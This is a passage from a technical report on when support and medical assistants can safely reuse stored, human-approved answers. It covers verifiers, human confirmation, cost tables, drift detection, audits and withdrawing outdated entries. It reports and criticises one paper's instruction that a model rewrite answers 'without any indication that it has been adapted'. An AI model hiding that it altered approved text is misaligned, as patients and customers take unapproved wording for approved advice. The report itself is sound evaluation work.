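| Chat prompts | 0.00 | +0.03 | +0.08 | +0.14 | +0.19 |
| Search queries | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.00 | +0.03 | +0.14 |
| Quora questions | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.05 | +0.10 | +0.12 |

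Training on a small sample can make the verifier worse, as it did on search. If 280 of every 1,000 questions are borderline, an operator who labels them all needs about 3,600 questions to collect 1,000 labels and more than 14,000 to collect 4,000. A small help desk may wait a year or more before training is worthwhile.

In another test, they trained on 4,000 examples and randomly reversed some of the labels. The benefit shrank steadily and reached zero when about 31% to 32% of the labels were wrong. At 40%, the effect was harmful. Real mistakes do more damage than random ones because people tend to make the same mistakes repeatedly. On one retailer's support messages, reversing 5% to 10% of the labels was enough to cancel the benefit.

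A large language model can check matches without this training, but its verdicts depend heavily on its instructions and on what it can look up. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had models review possible errors in AI-written medical notes. Changing only the instructions moved the share a model confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a model checked financial drafts that each contained one planted error. It caught none of the errors without looking anything up, 32% with one lookup and 100% with nine. An operator who uses a language model as the verifier should give it the entry's scope and source document, and retest it whenever its instructions change.

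### Larger models and sorting by verb

Using a larger verifier did not replace training. Xin and Abouelseoud tried a version with twice as many layers and a 278-million-parameter model that had learned from a wider range of search tasks. On each dataset, both had AUCs within 0.03 of the original's. These were all rerankers, which sort search results by relevance, so a large language model might still perform better.

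A reader of their work suggested allowing reuse only when both questions had the same main verb. This would prevent an answer to "How do I pause my subscription?" from being reused for "How do I cancel my subscription?" The check found a verb in both questions for 63% of borderline chat pairs and 27% of search pairs. It also missed reversals such as "convert audio to video" and "convert video to audio".

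Among chat pairs with verbs, the verifier's AUC was 0.86 overall and 0.77 when the verbs matched. Xin and Abouelseoud treat this drop as evidence against the rule requiring matching verbs, but it only shows that the remaining pairs were harder to judge. A stronger objection is that the rule rejected many good matches. Their figures imply that at least 2,600 of the 5,893 chat pairs it rejected were good, presumably because people can ask the same thing with "stop", "pause" or "suspend".

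Rules can work better when they compare more than one word and cover a narrow subject. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (Rathore, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a PayPal system for questions about business figures. The system reuses a stored answer only if it passes separate checks on the measure, region and period; the kind of analysis; the direction of change (growth or decline); and whether the answer is still current. The checks add about 20 milliseconds.

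In a test of 200 questions, the system reused 47 of the 54 answers that fitted and none of the 146 that did not. Rathore and colleagues wrote the test to target the errors their rules were designed to catch, and they expanded all 200 questions from 50 originals. Even with no errors among the 47 reused answers, a true error rate of 6% is plausible. The approach needs no training labels and suits a company whose questions use a fixed vocabulary, but patients describe their problems in too many ways for a list of measures and regions to cover.

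### Rewriting the stored answer

When a stored answer is a borderline match, a model can edit it to fit the new question instead of simply accepting or rejecting it. *TweakLLM* describes using a small language model to edit answers written by a larger one. In a survey of 175 students, 82.6% of ratings for edited answers to the closest matches were "satisfactory", compared with 77.4% for new answers from the larger model.

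Satisfaction is weak evidence that an answer is correct, and a panel of GPT-4o judges rated the rewritten answers less favorably. The panel rated the rewritten answer at least as good as the new one in 46% of comparisons when similarity was above 0.9, and in 33% when it was between 0.7 and 0.8. The models tested are old, and a current small model would probably do better.

Xin and Abouelseoud applied the idea to matches that their trained verifier had rejected. DeepSeek rewrote the stored answers and judged the results against answers written separately for the new questions. Between 22% and 61% of the rewritten answers failed, depending on the dataset. The failure rate was about as high when the original answer had been right, which suggests the judge was too strict. For example, it could fail a sound answer for giving "0.5 kg" where the reference gave "0.5–1". The true error rate was probably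 lower, but we can't tell from this test by how much.

Rewriting answers is a bigger problem in an answer store than in a cache, even when the rewriter is reliable, because a doctor approved particular words as the answer to a particular question. If a model changes "Avoid washing your hair for two weeks" to "Avoid swimming for two weeks", the new sentence looks just as authoritative, but no doctor has approved it. Two weeks may be wrong for swimming, since one surgeon in Sharma and colleagues' study would tell patients to avoid it for a month.

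*TweakLLM* makes this harder to notice by instructing the model to write "without any indication that it has been adapted or repurposed". An assistant backed by people should instead remove the approver's name and any mark of approval from rewritten text and treat it as a new draft. A person can then approve the draft, or the operator can send it unreviewed if it meets the standard for other model-written answers. Filling in an approved blank, such as a surgeon's chosen number of days, does not create a new draft, because the approver has already agreed to both the sentence and the allowed values.

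### Showing the match to a person

The other way to check a borderline match is to show it to a member of staff. They see the new question, the stored question and the stored answer, then either send that answer or write another. This should be quicker than writing every answer from scratch.

In Sharma and colleagues' study, eye surgeons took an average of 52.0 seconds to write an answer and 27.9 seconds to review a draft and edit it if needed. They edited about a quarter of the drafts, which took 50.2 seconds each, so reading and accepting a draft unchanged took about 21 seconds. Confirming a stored answer might therefore take about 40% as long as writing one.

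Savings in live services have been smaller. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that AI drafts cut clinicians' response times at NYU by about 20 seconds, or 7%. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than writing the reply themselves. Staff may also read many drafts that they never use. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals used only 19.4% of the drafts available to them. An approved answer should need less editing than a model's draft, but only if it fits the question.

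A greater danger is that people approve by habit. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave primary-care doctors AI drafts that included errors. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to epocrates, and missed the errors in two-thirds of them on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*. People could be even more likely to approve stored answers without checking, because a colleague has already approved them and most will be right.

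The errors people miss are often omissions. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated check and found an average of 0.27 errors in drafts that clinicians had used and 0.69 in drafts they had not. Clinicians were evidently avoiding some bad drafts, but a few subtle faults, such as failing to tell a patient when to seek urgent care, were slightly more common in the drafts they used. A stored answer would have the same kind of fault if it left out a condition the new patient needs.

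### The cost of 100 borderline questions

Suppose the store has the right answer to 80 of 100 borderline questions. An escalation costs £8 (£5 for labour and £3 for the customer's wait), and staff get 2% of their own replies wrong. Confirming a match costs £5, which includes £2 for labour, based on the surgeons' times, and the same £3 because the customer still waits for a person. If the person notices that the answer does not fit, writing a new one costs another £5. A model check costs a penny.

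The good verifier in the table approves 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, while the weak verifier approves 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Careful staff notice 18 of the 20 bad matches. Staff who approve by habit notice seven, about as many as the doctors in Biro and colleagues' study would have caught.

| Policy | Wrong answers sent | Staff, waiting and checks | Total if a mistake costs £20 | Total if a mistake costs £200 |
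|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse every match | 20 | £0 | £400 | £4,000 |
| Staff write every reply | 2 | £800 | £840 | £1,200 |
| Good verifier, staff answer the rest | 2.5 | £209 | £259 | £713 |
| Weak verifier, staff answer the rest | 8.6 | £225 | £396 | £1,937 |
| Careful staff confirm matches | 2.4 | £590 | £637 | £1,062 |
| Staff confirm by habit | 13.1 | £535 | £798 | £3,163 |

A good verifier is the cheapest choice whether mistakes are cheap or expensive, mainly because 74 customers get an answer without waiting for a person. A weak one saves almost nothing if mistakes are cheap, and costs more than having staff write every reply if they are expensive. Verifiers this weak are realistic. On search, between 21% and 50% of the matches that Xin and Abouelseoud's supplied model approved were wrong by the dataset's labels, compared with 11% for the weak verifier here.

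Human confirmation saves money only if people read the matches. If a mistake costs £200, they have to notice at least 18 of the 20 bad matches for confirmation to cost less than writing every reply themselves. If staff approve by habit, confirmation costs more than writing every reply once a mistake costs more than about £24. The saving also depends on how much labour confirmation takes. If confirming a match took only 7% less labour than writing a reply, as at NYU, the total would be £1,327 even with careful staff.

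An operator might also have staff confirm the 74 answers that the good verifier approved. This would cost about £375 more, and only two of those answers are wrong. Careful confirmation would be worthwhile if a mistake cost more than about £215, and habitual confirmation only above about £545. Confirmation therefore makes sense for advice about eye drops but not for delivery times.

### Keeping people from approving by habit

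A clearer screen may not make people's checks more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a screen that set out a task's requirements and an AI agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people that a model was right most of the time. After researching the model's answers online, people became more confident in those answers, including the wrong ones.

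Both results are about new output from AI systems, but a screen showing a similarity score of 0.95 and a green tick encourages the same response. It is better to hide the score and ask about a specific difference, such as "This answer is about cancelling. Does it also apply to pausing?" Staff also need enough time to check each match. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described checking AI output less carefully when they were in a hurry or thought the stakes were low.

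The operator can measure how attentively staff check matches by adding some that are known to be wrong and blocking those answers from going out. A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 is reading the matches, but one who catches only seven is not. If most of a team misses the wrong matches, staff should go back to writing replies without seeing the match.

Careless approvals also spoil the labels used to train a verifier. In the example, habitual approval would mark 13 of the 100 matches as right when they were wrong. That is well below the 30% of random errors that training could tolerate, but these errors are all false approvals, so most of the bad matches in the training data would be labelled as good.

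Staff can prevent much of this by writing the reply before they see the stored answer, as in the audits described earlier. This is the Krites method with a person as the judge. The first customer gets an individual reply, and an approved match adds another wording to the entry for later customers. The extra reading costs about £2. If 80% of matches pass and each later reuse saves an £8 escalation, an approved wording must prevent an average of 0.31 later escalations to cover that cost. Most questions in a small store may never recur in similar words, so staff could do this only for wordings that have already come up twice.

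## Keeping the policy accurate after launch

Before launch, staff answered every question, so the operator could compare any stored answer with a person's reply. After launch, most of the evidence comes from escalated questions. For example, when a patient's question goes to a nurse, the nurse's reply helps show whether the stored answer would have been right. Nobody finds out whether a stored answer the assistant sent was right unless someone audits it or the patient complains.

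Statisticians call such evidence selective labels, because a decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the judge releases them. The operator of an answer store is worse off than the court, because the missing outcomes are those of the answers customers received. Cui and colleagues point out that labels come from exactly the questions the cache did not answer.

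### Combining audits with escalated questions

Missing labels can make a working system look broken. The good verifier from the previous section approves 90% of right matches and 10% of wrong ones. If it checks 1,000 borderline matches, 800 of them right, the assistant reuses 740 answers, of which 720 are right, and sends 260 questions to staff. Only 80 of those 260 had a right stored answer, so an operator who looked only at escalated questions would think that the share of reusable matches had dropped from 80% to 31% on the day the verifier went live.

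Auditing 5% of the reused answers adds 37 labels, of which about 36 would be right. Pooling these with the escalated questions gives 116 right out of 297, or 39%, which is still far too low. Each audited answer represents 20 reused ones, while each escalated question represents only itself. The remedy is to weight each label by 1/q, where q is the probability that someone would check that match:

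$$\frac{36\times20+80}{37\times20+260}=\frac{800}{1000}=80\%$$

*PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses this weighting to evaluate software that decides which items can skip a human quality check. The software logs whether each label came from an escalation or an audit, and how likely the audit was. An answer store needs to log the same information, especially if the operator audits some entries more than others. New entries are worth auditing more often, because auditing 5% of reuses at random has a 36% chance of missing an entry that is wrong in all of its first 20 reuses.

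Retraining can also fail when the labels are skewed. Gao and colleagues retrained their model on a sample that concentrated on its recorded errors. When half of all items skipped review, the retrained model missed 72% of the low-quality items, compared with 16% after retraining on a representative random sample. An operator should therefore not retrain a verifier only on the matches that staff have corrected.

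### When escalations fall

Suppose that escalations fall from 700 to 600 per 1,000 questions. Staff may have added useful entries, or more bad matches may be getting past the threshold. These invented figures show how to tell the difference:

| Measure | Before | If the store has improved | If more bad matches get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalations per 1,000 questions | 700 | 600 | 600 |
| Wrong among reused answers, from audits | 5% | 5% | 15% |
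| Wrong answers sent per 1,000 questions | 15 | 20 | 60 |
| Customers who ask again within a week of a reused answer | 8% | 8% | 14% |

Audits provide the most direct evidence. At Pinterest, the share of items that skipped review rose from 20.5% to 42.0% after the new software went live, while the estimated share of low-quality items that it missed fell slightly. Without the audits, Pinterest could not have ruled out that reviewers had less to do because the software was missing more low-quality items.

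Repeat contacts are easier to count and cover every customer, but they reveal only the errors that customers notice. The count should include phone calls and emails, since someone who gets a useless answer may not try the assistant again. If customers stop using it, escalations fall even if its answers haven't improved.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia shows the risk of acting on one favourable number. In 2025 the bank said a new bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week and announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs. It reversed the cuts weeks later, ITPro reported. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, calls were increasing, and the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union had an interest in the dispute, but the bank's reversal makes the union's account more believable.

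Suppliers' dashboards can hide the same problem. Intercom explains in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* that it bills a conversation with its assistant, Fin, as resolved when the user gets an answer and does not ask for further help. A patient who follows the wrong advice without complaining would count as a success. In *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), an Intercom customer asks the company to report how many people open a new conversation within a set time, and notes that even someone who confirms that an answer worked may later discover that it didn't.

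Polite messages are not good evidence either. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026), which examines 70,450 support conversations, describes a customer who thanked the agent for help with a refund and then rated the service 1 out of 5. But low ratings don't prove that an answer was wrong, as the Alibaba experiment by Wang and colleagues suggested.

Some experts should keep reviewing answers after launch, even if the results before launch were good. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports on a support assistant that made errors in 9.3% of conversations in a controlled comparison. After launch, experts found errors in 1,644 of 13,615 reviewed consultations, or 12.1%. The comparison covered only 747 conversations across both groups, so the rise may be due to chance. Either way, the larger review gives a much more precise error rate for the live service.

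Someone should also use the assistant as a customer would. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an AI system whose 4,286 automated tests passed during most of its silent failures. The best way to find those failures was to have a person look at the product as a user, and the team made this a weekly half-hour session.

### Two customer-support accounts

Xin and Abouelseoud tested their verifier on several years of real customer support from two Twitter accounts, AmazonHelp and comcastcares. They paired each customer's message with the company's reply, trained the verifier on the earliest 70% of the borderline matches, and tested it on the rest.

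| | AmazonHelp | comcastcares |
|---|---|---|
| Message-and-reply pairs | 60,000 | 30,180 |
| Period | June 2015 to October 2017 | July 2014 to December 2017 |
| Borderline matches, training and test | 4,361 and 1,870 | 2,579 and 1,106 |
| Reusable share, training and test | 1.47% and 1.02% | 1.0% and 5.2% |
| AUC without training | 0.666 | 0.864 |
| AUC after training | 0.722 | 0.678 |

Training appeared to help on AmazonHelp, but the test period contained only about 19 reusable matches, too few to rule out luck. Training clearly hurt performance on comcastcares. Using 50 examples made almost no difference, but using 2,000 reduced the AUC to 0.295, which is worse than chance.

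Xin and Abouelseoud had no human judgments of whether an old reply would have suited a new customer, so they inferred this from Comcast's behaviour. If Comcast had sent nearly the same reply to two customers, they counted the first reply as reusable for the second customer. Many replies contained a name or an order number, so exact matching did not work, and they instead grouped replies with an embedding model and a similarity threshold of 0.92.

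These labels can be wrong in both directions. A company might send "Please message us your account number" to one customer with a billing error and another with a broken router, and the replies would count as a match although neither customer has received an answer. Two correct replies in different words count as a mismatch, which may partly explain why so few matches seemed reusable. The method also judges correctness by embedding similarity, so it could group two replies that differ only in "can" and "cannot". Xin and Abouelseoud did not tune the 0.92 threshold, and the messages date from before chatbots were common in customer support.

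Xin and Abouelseoud attribute the harm to the change in the reusable share from 1.0% to 5.2%, but the matches themselves must also have changed, because the proportion of good matches doesn't affect AUC. When they divided the comcastcares matches into eight consecutive periods, the untrained verifier's AUC was between 0.39 and 0.57 in the first six, then 0.81 and 0.88 in the last two. They suggest that Comcast's replies had become more standardised. The trained verifier had only about 26 reusable matches to learn from, all from the earlier periods, and those may have looked different from later ones.

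With so few reusable matches, even a good verifier would be little use. If 1% of borderline matches are reusable, the good verifier in the earlier example would be right about only 8% of the answers it approves. At 5.2%, it would be right about only 33%. An operator with traffic like this should send all borderline matches to staff.

For an operator with a better store, a fall in the reusable share is more dangerous than a rise. If the share drops from 80% to 50%, the answers the verifier approves go from 97% right to 90% right, even though the verifier and its settings haven't changed.

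### Two tests for a shift

Xin and Abouelseoud tried two standard methods for detecting a change in the reusable share. Both need only labels showing whether each match was reusable.

The two-proportion z-test compares an earlier group of matches with a recent one. If k₁ of n₁ earlier matches and k₂ of n₂ recent ones were reusable, and p is the reusable share of both groups combined, then

$$z=\frac{k_2/n_2-k_1/n_1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(1/n_1+1/n_2\right)}}$$

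The numerator is the change in the reusable share, and the denominator is roughly how much that change would vary by chance. Suppose 26 of 2,579 earlier matches were reusable, as on comcastcares, and 7 of 138 recent ones were. The shares are 1.01% and 5.07%, and the pooled share, p, is 33/2,717, or 1.21%. Dividing the change of 4.06 percentage points by the denominator, 0.957 points, gives a z of about 4.2. A z beyond 2.58 in either direction is significant at the 1% level, so the test would flag a shift.

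The formula overstates the certainty when reusable matches are this rare. A z of 4.2 implies that chance alone would produce such a difference about once in 40,000 tries, but an exact test gives about once in 1,000. The evidence is still strong, but an operator with counts this small should use the exact test.

The Page-Hinkley test updates a running total after each label instead of waiting for a whole group. In a common version, the total G changes like this:

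$$G_t=\max(0,\;G_{t-1}+x_t-p_0-d)$$

Here x is 1 if the latest match was reusable and 0 if not, p₀ is the earlier reusable share, and d is a small allowance for harmless variation. The test raises an alarm when G exceeds a limit. Xin and Abouelseoud set d at 0.005 and the limit at 8. With an earlier share of 1.01%, each reusable match adds 0.985 to G and every other match subtracts 0.015, so an alarm requires at least nine reusable matches close together. If the share rose to 5.2% and stayed there, the alarm would typically come after about 220 matches.

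Each account's test period was divided into eight groups, and each group was compared with the training period. On comcastcares, the z-test first flagged the fifth group, where the published result implies that about 15 of 138 matches were reusable. Page-Hinkley raised an alarm in the same group, at match 664 of 1,106. Neither test flagged a change on AmazonHelp.

The result for AmazonHelp is less reassuring than it looks, because the z-test couldn't have detected even a fall to zero reusable matches on that account. With about 234 matches in each group, such a fall would have given a p-value of about 0.06. The test works much better when most matches are reusable. A fall from 80% to 60% among 138 recent matches gives a z of about −5.6 if the earlier group is the same size as before.

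Page-Hinkley's settings also need adjusting. To detect a fall in the share of correct matches, the operator reverses the signs so that the total grows when matches are wrong. If 80% of matches were correct before the fall, the published settings would raise a false alarm roughly once every 500 labels. Increasing the allowance to 0.05 would reduce that to about once every 4,100 labels, but it would detect a real fall to 60% after about 53 labels instead of 41.

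Xin and Abouelseoud ran both tests on old data from two brands, using a label for every borderline match. A live assistant has labels only for escalated and audited matches, so the simplest option is to run the test on randomly audited answers alone. The test needs a new baseline after any change to the threshold or verifier, because the change itself could otherwise trigger the alarm.

### How quickly audits go out of date

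No detector can react until it has new labels. The morning after a company changes its leave policy, some of the stored answers are wrong, but the questions and scores may look exactly the same as before. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proves that old audits can't guarantee the current error rate without an assumption about how fast it can change.

Deng's method makes that assumption explicit. If U is the highest error rate consistent with the audits, a their average age, and L the fastest the error rate could plausibly rise, the operator may continue to automate only if

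$$U+L\,a\le\text{error limit}$$

Suppose at most 5% of reused answers may be wrong, and the error rate could rise by up to half a percentage point a month. If the audits are fresh, 59 correct answers in a row are enough to show with 95% confidence that the limit is met. If the audits are two months old on average, they have to show an error rate of at most 4%, which takes 74 correct answers in a row. An average age of six months requires 149, and at ten months no number is enough. The operator has to choose the assumed monthly rise in advance, perhaps from how often past policy changes made answers wrong.

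When the evidence is too old, Deng's approach sends the affected cases back to people. In Deng's simulations with fraud data, too few audits delayed automation, but beyond a certain point more audits increased the total workload.

### What to do when something changes

Staff should respond to some changes before anyone has measured their effect. The immediate response should take only minutes to carry out, even if it temporarily sends staff more questions.

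| What has changed | Do at once | Before returning to normal |
|---|---|---|
| A policy or other source document | Suspend every entry that depends on it | Have someone reread and approve each entry |
| The embedding model | Keep using the old one, or reuse answers only for identical wording | Replay past questions and choose a new threshold |
| Experts disagree about an answer | Suspend the entry | Have someone with authority decide, then relabel affected matches |
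| Audits or a detector suggest more wrong matches | Raise the threshold and send borderline matches to staff | Label recent matches, then reset the threshold and retrain the verifier if needed |

The links to source documents recorded at approval can be used to find outdated answers. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because a request can match an outdated answer perfectly. *FinCacheServe* (Zeng and Jin, 2026) keeps an index that lists every stored answer built on each document. When a document changes, the software withdraws those answers before it considers any later request. In a test with 208 requests and updated company filings, the system produced 46 outputs based on outdated sources without this check and none with it. Some of the 46 may still have been correct, since an update doesn't always affect the answer. A person can quickly reapprove stored answers that are still correct.

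An embedding model with the same name can produce different results in another version or set-up, which is why Xin and Abouelseoud reused the published embeddings for their main datasets. An operator can catch such a change by rescoring a fixed set of question pairs every day. A planned change is easier to handle because the operator can run the old and new models side by side while only the old one decides what customers receive. Pinterest ran its new software alongside the old system this way for three weeks before launch.

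One expert's opinion of a stored answer shouldn't influence another's. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a process in which an AI judge and a person label the same conversation independently. If they disagree, another reviewer sees both labels and the AI judge's reasoning before deciding. Two doctors could assess a stored answer in the same way, with the senior surgeon settling any disagreement. If disagreements become more common across many entries, the labelling instructions may need rewriting.

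A detected shift affects more than one entry, so raising the threshold makes sense while people label recent matches. In the earlier replay, raising it from 0.95 to 0.98 would send another 180 of every 1,000 questions to staff, who need enough time to answer them. Even if the reusable share has risen, as on comcastcares, the operator should stop relying on the verifier until it passes a test on recent matches, because a larger share of good matches doesn't mean that the verifier can recognise them.

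The labels should also record why each wrong answer went out. Pinterest records the cause when its software misses an item, such as a badly calibrated score, a mistake by the model or an unclear policy. For an answer store, the cause might be a false answer, a missing condition or a poor match. If most errors come from missing conditions, raising the threshold would give staff more work without fixing the main problem.

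### Withdrawing one wrong entry

Suppose that a shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14 on 1 June, but nobody updates the stored answer. A customer complains on 20 June. By then the assistant has reused the entry 400 times, 90 of them since the change. The shop can correct the problem in this order:

1. Stop the assistant from sending the answer under any of its approved wordings, but leave the questions in the search and make them trigger escalation. If staff simply delete the entry, the next customer's question may match the second-closest one, which could also be wrong.
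2. Find everything that came from the entry, such as translations, rewritten versions and longer answers that include the 30-day rule. Suspend these until someone has checked them.
3. Establish when the answer became wrong, and use the reuse log to find who received it after that. Here that means 90 customers. If the answer had been wrong from the start, it would be all 400.
4. Contact first the people who can still avoid harm. Someone who bought a coat ten days ago has four days left to return it. The message should state what was wrong, give the correct rule and explain what to do next. For customers who have already missed the 14 days because of the answer, the shop could honour the old period.
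5. Approve a new answer, send it to everyone waiting in the queue and put it in the store. Keep the old text marked as withdrawn, so that staff can see what customers were told.

In the second step, searching for similar text would find the wrong entries. An entry about a 30-day warranty may resemble the returns answer and still be correct, while an answer about exchanging gifts may depend on the return period without resembling it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, address the same problem in the long-term memory of AI agents. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the method follows recorded links from the old address to memories based on it, such as restaurant suggestions, and marks them for checking or for historical use only. It leaves unrelated memories alone and keeps the old address in case someone asks where the user used to live.

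In a test with 300 questions, removing the step that follows links raised the number of wrong answers from 3 to 11, though the difference could be due to chance. The test also supplied the links in advance. In an answer store, software has to record links whenever someone copies, merges or rewrites an entry, because reconstructing them after a complaint would take much longer.

The shop must also correct its audit results. At a 5% audit rate, reviewers would have checked four or five of the 90 wrong answers, and any reviewers who had not heard about the new policy would have marked them right. Each audited answer represents 20, so correcting those labels adds roughly 90 errors to June's estimate. The shop should also remove the false labels from the verifier's training data and give reviewers the new policy before they mark any more answers.
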